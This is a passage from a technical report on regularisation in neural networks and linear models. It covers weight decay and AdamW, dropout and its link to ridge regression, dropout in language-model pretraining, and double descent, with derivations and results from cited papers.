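Suppose we add the penalty $\frac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta\|^2$ to the loss of a network with weights $\theta$. The penalty's gradient is $\lambda\theta$. If $g$ is the gradient of the loss without the penalty, one step of gradient descent gives

$$\theta-\eta(g+\lambda\theta)=(1-\eta\lambda)\,\theta-\eta g .$$

Adding the squared penalty is thus the same as multiplying every weight by $1-\eta\lambda$ before the ordinary step. With $\eta=0.1$ and $\lambda=0.0005$, each step shrinks the weights by 0.005%. A weight that did not affect the loss would shrink by 39% over 10,000 steps. The calculation also holds for stochastic gradient descent, which estimates $g$ from a small random batch of examples at each step.

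This equivalence fails under Adam, a widely used training method. Adam divides the step for each weight by the typical size of that weight's recent gradients, so that weights with small gradients still change at a useful rate. If the penalty is part of the loss, Adam divides the penalty's gradient by the same amount. If two weights are equal in size, but one has gradients around 1 and the other around 0.01, the penalty shrinks the second about a hundred times as fast, as long as the penalty's gradient is small compared with both.

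Loshchilov and Hutter (2017), in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization*, prove that no choice of $\lambda$ in the squared penalty can make such a method shrink all weights at the same rate. Their alternative, AdamW, keeps the shrinkage out of the gradient:

1. Compute the gradient $g$ of the loss on a batch, without any penalty.
2. Update the running averages of the gradient and its square, $m\leftarrow0.9\,m+0.1\,g$ and $v\leftarrow0.999\,v+0.001\,g^2$.
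3. Divide $m$ by $1-0.9^t$ and $v$ by $1-0.999^t$ at step $t$, which corrects for starting both at zero. Call the results $\hat m$ and $\hat v$.
4. Update the weights, where $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero and $s_t$ is a factor that can vary the step size during training:

$$\theta\leftarrow\theta-s_t\left(\frac{\eta\,\hat m}{\sqrt{\hat v}+\epsilon}+\lambda\theta\right).$$

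Adam with a squared penalty differs only in using $g+\lambda\theta$ in step 1 and omitting $\lambda\theta$ from step 4.

The value of $\lambda$ needed for a given amount of weight decay depends on the version of the formula. In Loshchilov and Hutter's version, the learning rate does not multiply the decay term. *Navigating LLM Valley* (2026), a survey that calls AdamW the standard reference method for training language models, uses a version in which the learning rate multiplies both terms. With a learning rate of 0.001, a $\lambda$ of 0.01 in the survey's version equals 0.00001 in the original.

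Loshchilov and Hutter tested the change on image classifiers. Adding the squared penalty to Adam did not improve its best results. AdamW did substantially better and rivalled stochastic gradient descent. In runs of 1,800 epochs, its test error was 15% lower than Adam's in relative terms, on both CIFAR-10 and a low-resolution version of ImageNet. The best decay for AdamW also depended much less on the learning rate, which makes the two easier to tune.

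Longer training worked best with weaker decay. Loshchilov and Hutter suggest making the decay strength $\lambda$ proportional to one over the square root of the number of steps, so training four times as long would halve it. They base this rule on only a few experiments and recommend checking their results beyond image classification.

### Weight decay at the edge of stability

AdamW often reached both lower training loss and lower test error than Adam, so part of its advantage came from better optimisation. Researchers have recently studied how weight decay affects the course of training.

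In the least-squares formula, if $\eta d^2$ is above 2, each step overshoots the target by more than the distance it started from, and the coefficient swings ever more widely. Gradient descent is therefore stable only where the curvature of the loss, here $d^2$, is below $2/\eta$. In a neural network, the curvature changes as the weights move. The largest curvature in any direction, called the sharpness, typically rises during training until it reaches about $2/\eta$ and then hovers there. The loss then goes up on some steps but keeps falling over longer stretches. Researchers call this regime the edge of stability.

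In *Does Weight Decay Enhance Training Stability?*, Saether, Kolic and colleagues (2026) trained small networks on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, using all the images to compute each gradient. Weight decay slowed the rise in sharpness and delayed the onset of the edge of stability in both fully connected networks and convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across an image.

After that, the sharpness in the convolutional networks still reached about $2/\eta$, but weight decay damped its oscillations. In the fully connected networks, decay above a critical strength made the sharpness settle well below the usual limit. With $\eta=0.02$ and a decay of 0.02, simple theory gives a limit of 99.98, which is $2/\eta$ minus the 0.02 that the penalty adds to the curvature, but the sharpness settled at about 80. The loss still rose on many individual steps, even though the sharpness was below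 the limit.

The explanation follows from one gradient step. Write $S$ for the sharpness and $\nabla S$ for its gradient. A step of size $\eta$ with decay $\lambda$ moves the weights by $-\eta(g+\lambda\theta)$, which changes the sharpness by roughly

$$\eta\big(-g\cdot\nabla S-\lambda\,\theta\cdot\nabla S\big).$$

The term $-g\cdot\nabla S$ is normally positive and drives the rise in sharpness. If shrinking all the weights would lower the sharpness, $\theta\cdot\nabla S$ is positive and decay opposes the rise. Once the decay term is larger, the sharpness stops growing before it reaches $2/\eta$. Saether and colleagues measured both terms and found that this happened in the fully connected networks but not in the convolutional ones. They do not know why the architectures differ.

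Strong weight decay did not worsen the test loss in these experiments, but this is not evidence that weight decay prevented overfitting. The networks were small, and the analysis does not cover random batches or Adam, which most practical training uses.

### Weight decay and error on new data

Wang, Kevrekidis and Belkin (2026) connect weight decay to prediction more directly in *A Theoretical Analysis of Generalization Dynamics in Neural Networks under Gradient Descent*. They divide the input space into cells, one around each training input, and bound the error on new data by the sum of three parts. The data error is how badly a training outcome, including its noise, represents the true function across its cell. The optimisation error is the misfit at the training inputs. The prediction variation is how much the network's output changes between a training input and the rest of its cell.

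Weight decay reduces the prediction variation. If $V_0$ is a bound on it at some point in training, then $k$ steps later it is at most

$$(1-2\eta\lambda)^k\,V_0+\text{remainder}.$$

With $\eta\lambda=0.00001$, the first term takes about 35,000 steps to halve. A network may fit its training data much sooner. In theory, the error on new data can then keep falling long after the training error has levelled off. This delayed improvement, known as grokking, occurs in some small networks.

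The remainder is small only when the training loss, its gradient and the weights are already small. Each layer must also be nearly homogeneous, meaning that scaling its input or weights scales its output in a regular way, and the weights must stay near a perfect fit long enough for the first term to shrink.

The proof also assumes squared error, gradients computed from all the data, and a network whose layers each add a correction to their input. At least one layer must have more parameters than there are training outcomes. The activation functions must be smooth, which rules out the common ReLU function, which returns its input when positive and zero otherwise. Finally, the perfect fits must form a barrier between the starting weights and zero, so that weights shrinking towards zero must reach a perfect fit.

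Even when all this holds, the bound is not very informative for noisy data. Its noise term is at least $6\sigma^2$ and does not change during training, whereas an interpolating model's excess error at the training inputs is $\sigma^2$. The theory is therefore more useful for understanding how a network predicts between noise-free training examples than how weight decay limits the fitting of noise.

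In *Weight Decay and Neuron Condensation*, Xu, Lin and colleagues (2026) studied the delay in a network small enough to follow unit by unit. It had one input and 200 ReLU units, started from large random weights, and learned a simple function from four training points. The training loss reached its minimum at epoch 447, when the units still pointed in many different directions. Weight decay then shrank the units until about epoch 16,000. By epoch 80,000 they had gathered into two tight groups, and the learned function was close to the true one. Units that point the same way act as a single unit, so the final network behaved like a much smaller one.

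The researchers' analysis of the three stages applies only to networks with a single hidden layer and large initial weights. They also trained a small transformer, the type of network behind current language models, on a task that combines pairs of symbols. With strong weight decay, it did substantially better on two pairs left out of the training data than it did without weight decay. Large networks can also predict well without weight decay, so it is not the only way to reach a simpler solution.

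## Dropout

Dropout switches off randomly chosen units during training, so the set of active units changes from one example to the next. Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues introduced it in 2012, and *Dropout* (Srivastava, Hinton and colleagues, 2014) describes it in full. Here $q$ is the probability of keeping a unit, which the 2014 paper writes as $p$. Many later papers instead give the probability of dropping a unit, so a "dropout rate of 0.1" in those papers means $q=0.9$.

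### The algorithm

Training with dropout works like this:

1. Take a training example. For each input and hidden unit, draw a random number that is 1 with probability $q$ and 0 otherwise, and multiply the unit's output by it. The units that remain form a "thinned" network.
2. Compute the prediction and the gradient of the loss on the thinned network. The weights of a dropped unit get a gradient of zero from this example.
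3. Repeat for every example in the batch, with new random draws each time.
4. Average the gradients over the batch and update the weights as usual.
5. After training, switch all the units on and multiply each unit's outgoing weights by $q$.

Suppose a unit adds up signals of 2, 2 and −3 from three units below it, for a total of 1. With $q=0.5$, dropout produces eight equally likely totals: 0, 2, 2, −3, 4, −1, −1 and 1. Their average is 0.5, which equals the total in the full network after step 5 halves the weights. Without step 5, the total at test time would be twice the average during training.

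The match is exact only for the total. If the unit then applies the ReLU function, which turns negative totals into zero, the eight outputs average 1.125, while the full network with halved weights gives 0.5. To test whether this matters, Srivastava and colleagues used handwritten digits to compare the scaled network with a slower method, which samples many thinned networks for each test image and averages their predictions. The slower method needed about 50 networks to do as well, and using more reduced the error by less than one standard deviation.

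Popular software usually does the scaling during training instead, as Clara, Langer and Schmidt-Hieber (2024) note in *Dropout Regularization Versus ℓ2-Penalization in the Linear Model*. The software divides the output of each surviving unit by $q$ and leaves the weights unchanged at test time. The formulas below use this version.

Srivastava and colleagues recommend keeping each hidden unit with a probability $q$ of 0.5 to 0.8, and each input, such as a pixel, with a probability of about 0.8. Dropout leaves fewer units active, so if a layer works best with 500 units without it, they suggest using at least $500/q$, or 1,000 at $q=0.5$. The random draws also make the gradients noisy, and training typically takes two to three times as long. To speed it up, they use much higher learning rates and cap the norm of the weights entering each unit (the square root of their sum of squares). If the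 norm exceeds the cap, often 3 or 4, they scale the weights down to meet it.

### Averaging networks and separating units

One explanation from Srivastava and colleagues is that dropout reduces overfitting by approximating an average over many networks. Each choice of which units to drop leaves a different thinned network, so 20 units give more than a million of them. These networks all share one set of weights, and when there are many units, training samples only a small fraction of the networks. At test time, the full network with scaled weights approximates the average of their predictions.

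Averaging models' predictions lowers variance if their errors differ. If ten predictions have equal variance, their average has a tenth of that variance when they are independent and 91% of it when every pair has a correlation of 0.9. Dropout gives every thinned network equal weight, whereas a Bayesian neural network gives more weight to parameter settings that fit the data and the prior well. On a genetics task with 2,932 training examples, the Bayesian network scored 623 bits, dropout 567 and an ordinary network with early stopping 440 (higher is better). However, the Bayesian method is slow to train and hard to use on large networks.

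The other explanation is that dropout reduces what the paper calls co-adaptation, where units rely on one another. In ordinary training, a unit's gradient depends on what all the other units are doing, so one unit may end up correcting another's mistakes. These corrections can work on the training examples but fail on new ones. With dropout at $q=0.5$, each of the other units is missing half the time, so a unit has to be useful alongside many different sets of units.

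To look for this effect, Srivastava and colleagues trained two networks, each with 256 hidden units, to reproduce images of digits. With dropout, the units responded to edges, strokes and spots. Without it, single units did not seem to detect anything meaningful. But the two networks had similar errors on test images, so the experiment does not show that the change in the units improves predictions. Chizat, Marion and Yesbay still describe both explanations as hypothetical in *Phase Diagram of Dropout for Two-Layer Neural Networks in the Mean-Field Regime* (2025).

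Mori and Mignacco (2025), in *Analytic theory of dropout regularization*, studied a network simple enough to describe with exact equations. In one example, a network with two hidden units learns to imitate a single target unit from outputs with added noise. Each hidden unit's weights have a part that points towards the target and a random part that comes largely from noise. The effects of the two random parts add up if the parts are alike and partly cancel if they are unrelated.

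Without dropout, both units train on the same examples and pick up much the same noise. With $q=0.68$, each unit trains alone some of the time, and their random parts become less correlated. Each unit gets fewer updates and so aligns less closely with the target, but the error on new data is still substantially lower. Mori and Mignacco find that the best $q$ is close to 1 when the outcomes contain no noise and falls as the noise variance grows.

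### In linear regression, dropout is a ridge penalty

A linear regression is a network without hidden layers, so dropout can only remove inputs. Let $r_{ij}$ be 1 with probability $q$ and 0 otherwise. The prediction for example $i$ is then

$$\tilde y_i=\sum_{j=1}^{p}\frac{r_{ij}}{q}\,x_{ij}\beta_j .$$

Each factor $r_{ij}/q$ has mean 1 and variance $q(1-q)/q^2=(1-q)/q$. The prediction therefore has the usual mean, $\sum_j x_{ij}\beta_j$, and a variance of $\frac{1-q}{q}\sum_j x_{ij}^2\beta_j^2$. The expected squared error of a random prediction is the squared error of its mean plus its variance. Adding up over the training examples gives the objective that dropout minimises on average:

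$$\|y-X\beta\|^2+\frac{1-q}{q}\sum_{j=1}^{p}s_j\beta_j^2,\qquad s_j=\sum_{i=1}^{n}x_{ij}^2 .$$

This is the ridge objective with a separate penalty for each coefficient, equal to $(1-q)/q$ times the sum of squares of its predictor. The factor $(1-q)/q$ is 0.25 at $q=0.8$, 1 at $q=0.5$ and 9 at $q=0.1$.

Unlike ordinary ridge regression, this version does not depend on the units of the inputs, because a change of units that shrinks $\beta_j^2$ enlarges $s_j$ by the same factor.

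If every predictor has mean zero and variance 1, each $s_j$ is about $n$, and dropout is ridge with $\lambda=n(1-q)/q$. In the earlier example with ninety weak predictors, the best ridge penalty is 90 for any $n$. At a fixed $q$, the dropout penalty grows in proportion to $n$, so the best $q$ is $n/(n+90)$, which rises towards 1 as $n$ grows. The table shows errors on new data, where 1 is the lowest possible. The least-squares column is exact, and the rest comes from the same large-sample formula as before.

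| Training examples | Least squares | Dropout, $q=0.5$ | Dropout, best $q$ | Best $q$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 11.00 | 1.59 | 1.59 | 0.53 |
| 1,000 | 1.10 | 1.29 | 1.09 | 0.92 |
| 10,000 | 1.01 | 1.25 | 1.01 | 0.99 |

With 100 examples, dropping half the inputs removes most of the error that least squares adds. With 1,000 examples, dropping half the inputs gives worse predictions than no regularisation, and even the best $q$ barely reduces the error.

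### Where the ridge comparison stops working

The derivation averages over all possible random draws, but training uses a new draw at each step. Clara and colleagues prove that with a fixed learning rate, the coefficients keep some extra random variation however long training runs. Averaging the coefficients over the training steps removes it.

A variant of dropout predicts with all the inputs and uses the random draws only to skip some of the updates. It converges to the ordinary least squares solution, so it does not regularise. Dropout's ridge penalty therefore comes from leaving inputs out of the prediction.

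In very wide networks, dropout can act much like that variant. Chizat and colleagues analyse networks with one hidden layer whose output is the average of $m$ units. Dropping units at random adds variance to this average in proportion to $1/m$, so for a fixed $q$ the penalty shrinks as the network widens. They prove that the penalty remains in the infinite-width limit only if the learning rate is of order $1/m$, which is too small to be practical. At larger learning rates, dropout has the same effect in this limit as computing the full gradient and then skipping the updates of randomly chosen units.

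In a nonlinear network, skipping updates might still matter because, as Chizat and colleagues argue, it lets some units take larger steps than would otherwise be stable. Their proofs cover squared error, gradients computed from all the data, and smooth units with bounded outputs, so they don't show how much of the penalty remains in the networks people use.

### Rare but informative predictors

Wager, Wang and Liang (2013), in *Dropout Training as Adaptive Regularization*, extended the linear result to logistic regression and related models. Let $z_i=\sum_jx_{ij}\beta_j$, and let $\pi_i=1/(1+e^{-z_i})$ be the predicted probability that $y_i=1$. The cross-entropy loss is

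$$\log(1+e^{z_i})-y_iz_i .$$

Dropout does not change the mean of $z_i$, so it leaves the second term unchanged on average. The first term curves upwards, so random variation in $z_i$ raises its average by about half the curvature, which is $\pi_i(1-\pi_i)$, times the variance of $z_i$. The total increase is approximately

$$\frac12\cdot\frac{1-q}{q}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{p}\pi_i(1-\pi_i)\,x_{ij}^2\beta_j^2 .$$

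Suppose a word occurs in ten of 1,000 film reviews, and $x_{ij}$ is 1 if review $i$ contains the word and 0 if it doesn't. The word's coefficient adds to the dropout penalty only through those ten reviews, and it adds little if the predictions for them are confident, because $\pi_i(1-\pi_i)$ is 0.25 at a probability of 50% and about 0.01 at 99%. An ordinary squared penalty would be the same for this coefficient as for an equal one on a word that occurs in every review. Wager and colleagues therefore predicted that dropout would do better than a squared penalty when some predictors are rare but informative.

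In logistic regression, dropout benefits a rare predictor only if that predictor occurs together with others in a way that makes the joint prediction confident. Dropout therefore favours predictors that work well together, which is in tension with the idea that it breaks up such combinations.

"Dropout Training as Adaptive Regularization" (Wager, Wang and Liang, 2013) tests whether dropout predicts better than a squared penalty when informative predictors are rarely active. The simulation used 75 training examples and 1,050 predictors. Fifty predictors were informative, each active in only 4% of cases, and the other 1,000 were noise. On test cases with some informative predictors active, dropout was right 73% of the time and the squared penalty 66%. Over all test cases, most of which contained no usable signal, dropout was right 55% of the time and the squared penalty 53%.

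On six sets of real documents, dropout was between 0.6 and 1.9 percentage points more accurate than logistic regression with a squared penalty. The formula for dropout's penalty does not contain the outcomes $y_i$, so Wager and colleagues could also use unlabelled documents to estimate the penalty. This raised accuracy further on five of the six sets and lowered it on the other.

*On the Inductive Bias of Dropout* (2014) constructs data sources for which dropout provably suits linear classification better than a squared penalty on the weights, and others for which the reverse is true. It also proves that the dropout penalty, unlike a squared penalty, does not always grow as a single weight moves away from zero.

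### The 2014 experiments

Srivastava and colleagues compared dropout with other methods on MNIST, using the same network each time and tuning every method on validation data.

| Regularisation | Test error on MNIST |
|---|---|
| Squared penalty | 1.62% |
| Squared penalty, with a lasso penalty late in training | 1.60% |
| Cap on weight norms | 1.35% |
| Dropout and squared penalty | 1.25% |
| Dropout and cap on weight norms | 1.05% |

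On the 10,000 test images, the best combination, dropout with the cap, made 57 fewer mistakes than the squared penalty. The cap alone made 27 fewer, and adding dropout removed another 30. Another network trained with dropout and the cap reached an error of 0.95% without early stopping, even though it had over 65 million parameters and only 60,000 training images.

Gains on other data sets varied a lot:

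| Data | Training examples | Error without dropout | Error with dropout | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers in street photographs | 600,000 | 3.95% | 2.55% | 35% |
| CIFAR-100, small pictures in 100 classes | 50,000 | 43.48% | 37.20% | 14% |
| Speech sounds | 1.1 million | 23.4% | 21.8% | 7% |
| Reuters news articles by topic | 200,000 | 31.05% | 29.62% | 5% |

Srivastava and colleagues suggest that dropout gave only a small gain on Reuters articles because overfitting was not a serious problem with so many training examples. That may be right, but it cannot be the whole explanation, since the house-number set was three times as large and had the biggest relative gain. How much a network overfits also depends on its size, the noise in the data and the kind of input.

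A cleaner test used the same network, with $q=0.5$ for hidden units and 0.8 for inputs, and varied only the number of MNIST training images, from 100 to 50,000. Dropout gave no improvement with 100 or 500 images. As the training set grew further, the gain rose to a peak and then declined.

With very few images, there was plenty of overfitting to remove, but the network could memorise the images even with units dropped at random. With many images, there was less overfitting to remove. The linear formula has a similar pattern. At a fixed $q$ the penalty is proportional to $n$, so it can be too weak for a small data set and too strong for a large one.

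With a fixed network on MNIST, test error was roughly flat for $q$ between 0.4 and 0.8. It rose as $q$ approached 1 and also at low values, where training error was high too because too few units were active.

### Dropout only at the start of training

As data sets grew, researchers used less dropout. *Dropout Reduces Underfitting* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2023) reports that the usual drop probability fell from 0.5 in early networks to 0.1 in later ones, and to zero in some recent image models. In the paper's ImageNet experiments, the best drop probability was lower with more data or a smaller model, and in some cases it was zero.

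"Dropout Reduces Underfitting" (Liu et al., 2023) reported that dropout in a small model made the gradients from different batches point in more similar directions, but only for about the first 1,000 steps. The paper therefore proposed early dropout, which applies dropout early in training and then switches it off. The small model's accuracy on ImageNet was 73.9% without dropout, 67.9% with a drop probability of 0.1 throughout training, and 74.3% with early dropout.

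Early dropout also lowered the small model's final training loss from 3.443 to 3.394, so the model gained by fitting its training data better. There is less reason to expect early dropout to help a model that overfits. A larger model that already benefited from ordinary dropout had an accuracy of 78.7% with either method.

### Language models that see each text once

Developers usually train large language models in a single pass over a very large collection of text. In *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining* (2025), Liu, Bauer and Manning tested dropout in this setting. They trained BERT models, which fill in missing words, and two Pythia models, with 160 million and 1.4 billion parameters, which predict the next word. They compared training without dropout to training with drop probabilities of 0.1 or 0.3. On the Pythia models they also tried early dropout, which applies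 dropout only during the first 35% of training.

The models trained without dropout did better on every measure of ability:

- They had a lower loss on held-out text.
- The Pythia models more often gave the higher probability to the grammatical sentence in pairs where only one sentence was grammatical.
- The BERT models answered questions about a passage more accurately after further training on that task.
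- The BERT models were also better at judging whether one sentence follows from another, though only marginally.

Early dropout was also worse than no dropout. In a separate comparison on the larger Pythia model, a drop probability of 0.15 did less harm than 0.3.

The results for images in 2014 and for language models in 2025 differ because the amount of overfitting differed. The first time a model trains on a piece of text, its weights do not yet depend on that text, so its loss there is an error on new data. The gradient is then, on average, the gradient of the error on new data, and following it reduces that error. This no longer holds on a second pass, because the weights already depend on the text and its chance features. The 2014 networks trained on the same images many times, so their training error could fall far below their error on new data. A single pass leaves almost no such gap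 for dropout to close, but dropout still adds noise to the gradients and restricts the fit.

Mori and Mignacco's networks also saw each example only once, but dropout helped them. Each step fits part of the noise in its own example, and dropout stopped the two hidden units from fitting the same noise. In their equations, the effect of outcome noise on the best $q$ becomes negligible as the learning rate goes to zero. The experiments of Liu, Bauer and Manning suggest that in language models any such gain is smaller than the harm dropout does.

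In *STLM Engineering Report*, Hillier, Guertler and colleagues (2024) tried several dropout schedules on language models with about 50 million parameters. On a large web collection, the error on held-out text was 2.29 without dropout and 2.34 with a constant drop probability of 0.1. On a small text repeated during training, the same dropout lowered the error from 2.26 to 1.88.

Ending early dropout abruptly gave 2.33 on the large collection, while fading it out over the first 5,000 steps gave 2.26. Liu, Bauer and Manning tested only an abrupt end, so fading it out might have done slightly better in their models too. Hillier and colleagues call their gain weak and have not shown that it holds for other model sizes or training methods. They also found that dropout made the gradients from different batches less alike throughout training, the opposite of what Liu, Xu and colleagues saw in image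 models.

*From GPT-2 to gpt-oss*, by Raschka, reports that most language models since GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, have not used dropout. Raschka assumes that GPT-2 had it only because the original transformer did, and saw no real benefit from it in small replications of GPT-2. Dropout remains common when developers adapt a trained model to a small data set. Liu, Bauer and Manning used drop probabilities of 0.1 and 0.15 when they trained their BERT models further on question-answering and sentence tasks, because that training repeated the same examples two or three times.

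## Models that fit their training data exactly and still predict well

The ninth-degree polynomial at the start of this report passed through ten noisy points and predicted badly everywhere else. Large neural networks often fit their training data just as exactly, yet many predict well on new cases.

### Networks that can memorise random labels

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, tested how much a standard image network can memorise. They replaced the labels of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images with labels drawn at random from the ten classes and trained the networks with the same settings they had used for the true labels. A small version of the Inception network, with 1.65 million weights, learned every random label. It classified 9.8% of test images correctly, about the same as guessing.

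On the real labels, the same network also reached 100% training accuracy, but it classified 85.8% of the test images correctly without weight decay, dropout or altered copies of the images. Other networks behaved similarly:

| Network | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, real labels, no regularisers | Test accuracy, real labels, with regularisers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception (small) | 100% | 85.8% | 89.1% |
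| AlexNet (small) | 99.8% | 76.1% | 81.2% |
| Fully connected, three hidden layers | 100% | 52.4% | 53.4% |

The regularisers were weight decay and, for the first two networks, random cropping of the training images.

Regularisers mattered more on ImageNet. A larger Inception network learned 95.2% of more than a million random labels. On real labels, its test accuracy without regularisers was 59.8%, far above the 0.1% expected from guessing among a thousand classes. Adding altered copies of the images raised the accuracy to 73.0%, and adding weight decay and dropout as well raised it to 77.8%, a total gain of 18 points.

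These results undermine a common explanation of why models predict well. Many theoretical bounds on the gap between training error and error on new data depend on how well a family of functions can fit random labels, a quantity called Rademacher complexity. If the family fits random labels perfectly, the bound is too loose to be useful. Zhang and colleagues used the same network, training method and number of images for the runs with true and random labels, so any explanation based only on those three things must predict the same gap for both. The actual gaps were 14 points with true labels and 90 with random ones.

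Memorising takes few weights. Zhang and colleagues prove that a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units can fit any outcomes for $n$ distinct examples of $d$ inputs with only $2n+d$ weights. Their construction works like this:

1. Choose $d$ weights that turn each example into a single number, different for every example, and sort the examples by that number.
2. Give each of $n$ hidden units a threshold, placed just below the number of one example. A unit outputs zero for every example below its threshold.
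3. Only the first unit is active on the first example, so set its output weight to fit that example.
4. The second example activates the first two units. The first weight is already fixed, so set the second to make up the difference, and continue in this way to the last example.

### A peak, then a second fall

In *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off* (2018), Belkin, Hsu and colleagues measured what happens as a model grows past the size needed to fit its training data exactly. They used 10,000 handwritten digits from MNIST and a network whose first layer keeps its random starting weights, so training only fits the coefficients of $N$ random functions of the image by least squares. When several sets of coefficients fitted equally well, they chose the one with the smallest norm.

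As $N$ grew, test error fell, then rose to a sharp peak at $N=10{,}000$, where the model first became able to fit every example and had no predictive ability. Beyond the peak, test error fell again and ended below its earlier minimum. Belkin and colleagues called this curve double descent. They also found it in random forests, which average many decision trees, and in fully trained networks with one hidden layer. The peak was already known, and *A Brief Prehistory of Double Descent* (2020) cites work from as early as 1989.

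In *Deep Double Descent* (2019), Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues found the pattern in modern networks and proposed that the peak occurs where the effective model complexity of the training procedure is close to $n$. They define this complexity as the largest number of examples the procedure can fit with a training error near zero. Since the definition covers the whole procedure, longer training raises a network's complexity just as adding weights does.

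*Deep Double Descent* reports experiments on image networks of different widths, trained for up to 4,000 epochs without weight decay or dropout. On CIFAR-100, test error peaked near the width at which the networks could just fit the training set, even with the original labels. On CIFAR-10, it levelled off there with the original labels and peaked only when some training images had wrong labels. Changes that made the training set harder to fit, such as more wrong labels or cropped images, moved the peak towards larger networks.

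Training time had a similar effect. With 20% wrong labels, the test error of a large network fell, rose as the network began to fit the last examples, and then fell again. A medium-sized network that could only just fit the data had the ordinary U-shaped test error curve, so it did best when training stopped early. Very small networks never reached the threshold and kept improving.

More data can also raise test error near the peak, because a larger training set moves the peak to larger models. Nakkiran and colleagues trained translation networks on 4,000 and on 18,000 sentence pairs. For some network sizes, the networks trained on 18,000 pairs had the higher test loss.

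### Least squares with more predictors than examples

The linear example from earlier in the report explains the peak. With $p>n$, infinitely many sets of coefficients fit the training data exactly. The usual choice is the set with the smallest sum of squares,

$$\hat\beta=X^\top(XX^\top)^{-1}y .$$

In linear regression, the exact fit with the smallest weight norm is the limit of ridge regression as $\lambda$ goes to zero. *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation* (Hastie, Montanari and colleagues, 2019) shows that gradient descent starting from zero also converges to this fit. Each step adds a linear combination of the training inputs to the weights, and only one exact fit has weights of that form.

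A case with one training example shows why extra predictors make an exact fit less harmful. Suppose the example's $p$ predictors are each 1 or −1 at random, and its outcome is 1, which is entirely noise. The smallest coefficients that fit it exactly are all $1/p$ in size. On a new example, the $p$ contributions of $\pm1/p$ mostly cancel, adding only $1/p$ to the average squared error. But real effects mostly cancel too, so the fit recovers on average only a fraction $1/p$ of the squared length of the true coefficients.

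For $n$ examples with independent Gaussian predictors of variance 1, Belkin, Hsu and Xu (2019), in *Two models of double descent for weak features*, derive the exact error on new data:

$$\sigma^2+\|\beta\|^2\Big(1-\frac np\Big)+\sigma^2\,\frac{n}{p-n-1}\qquad(p\ge n+2).$$

The middle term is the error from the signal that the fit misses. Without noise, $\hat\beta$ is the projection of $\beta$ onto the space spanned by the $n$ training examples, and for Gaussian inputs this keeps on average a fraction $n/p$ of the squared length of $\beta$. The last term is the error from fitting noise. It is the earlier $\sigma^2p/(n-p-1)$ for $p<n$ with $n$ and $p$ exchanged. Both noise terms grow without limit as $p$ approaches $n$, which produces the peak.

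With $n=100$, $\sigma^2=1$ and $\|\beta\|^2=1$:

| Predictors $p$ | Missed signal | Fitted noise | Error on new data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 110 | 0.09 | 11.11 | 12.2 |
| 200 | 0.50 | 1.01 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 0.90 | 0.11 | 2.0 |
| Always predict zero | 1.00 | 0 | 2.0 |

The error falls sixfold from the first row to the third, but the model with 1,000 predictors is still very slightly worse than one that ignores them all and predicts zero. In this example the error falls the second time because the model's predictions slowly approach zero. Hastie and colleagues show that this always happens in large samples when the predictors have equal variance and $\|\beta\|^2\le\sigma^2$. With a stronger signal, $\|\beta\|^2=5$, the best exact fit has about 181 predictors and an error of 4.5, compared with 6 for predicting zero.

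The polynomial with ten coefficients, fitted to ten points, was at the peak in test error. Windows on Theory's *Deep Double Descent* (2019) shows a polynomial of degree 1,000, fitted by gradient descent, that also passes through every training point but stays close to the true curve.

The formula also covers cases where more data increases the error, which *More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression* (2019) studies by keeping $p$ fixed while $n$ grows. With 200 predictors and the same signal and noise as in the table, the error is 2.5 at 100 examples, 10.6 at 180 and 3.0 at 300. Tripling the data from 100 to 300 examples therefore raises the error, and it takes about 400 examples to reduce it to 2.0.

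### When extra predictors help

In the table above, the total signal stays the same as $p$ grows, so each predictor carries less of it. Larger models have a better chance of predicting well when the added predictors bring signal that smaller models lack. Belkin, Hsu and Xu analyse this case with 40 examples, noise of variance 0.04 and 100 predictors that all affect the outcome, with squared coefficients that sum to 1. The analyst uses a random subset of the predictors, and the effects of the others act as extra noise. Their formula gives the middle column below, and Dobriban and Wager's large-sample formula for ridge gives the last.

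| Predictors used | Least squares, smallest coefficients | Ridge, best penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.04 | 1.04 |
| 20 | 1.72 | 0.98 |
| 40 | infinite | 0.92 |
| 60 | 1.57 | 0.85 |
| 80 | 0.89 | 0.77 |
| 100 | 0.67 | 0.66 |

Here the exact fit on all 100 predictors beats every smaller model. This happens whenever $\|\beta\|^2/\sigma^2$ exceeds $D/(D-n-1)$, where $D$ is the total number of predictors. The threshold is 1.7 and the ratio is 25. But if the analyst knew which predictors had the largest effects and added them in that order, the best model would have at most $n$ predictors, as in the textbook account.

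Hastie and colleagues describe another favourable case, in which each predictor is a noisy measurement of the same few hidden variables. A thousand such predictors give a more accurate estimate of the hidden variables than a hundred do, so the error keeps falling as $p$ grows if this structure is strong enough. Pixels in a photograph are plausibly closer to this case than to independent random numbers.

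### A tuned penalty removes the peak

In the last table, ridge's error has no peak and falls with every added predictor. Nakkiran, Venkat and colleagues (2020), in *Optimal Regularization Can Mitigate Double Descent*, prove that this holds for models of this kind at any sample size. They also prove that, with independent Gaussian predictors of equal variance, more data never increases ridge's expected test error at its best penalty.

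The second proof is short. The best penalty is $\lambda=p\sigma^2/\|\beta\|^2$ for every $n$, and at that penalty the error is

$$\sigma^2+\mathbb{E}\sum_{j=1}^{p}\frac{\sigma^2}{d_j^2+\lambda},$$

where the $d_j$ are the singular values of $X$, with zeros filling up the list when $n<p$. An extra example can only raise the singular values or leave them alone, so no term in the sum can grow. With 200 predictors, the best penalty is 200, and the large-sample error falls from 1.78 at 100 examples to 1.65 at 180 and 1.50 at 300, where the unpenalised fit went from 2.5 to 10.6 to 3.0.

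Nakkiran and colleagues give a counterexample, with non-Gaussian predictors and noise that varies between inputs, in which tuned ridge regression predicts worse with more data. For correlated Gaussian predictors, they conjecture, with only numerical support, that more data doesn't make it worse. They report that a tuned squared penalty also smoothed out the test-error curve for convolutional networks.

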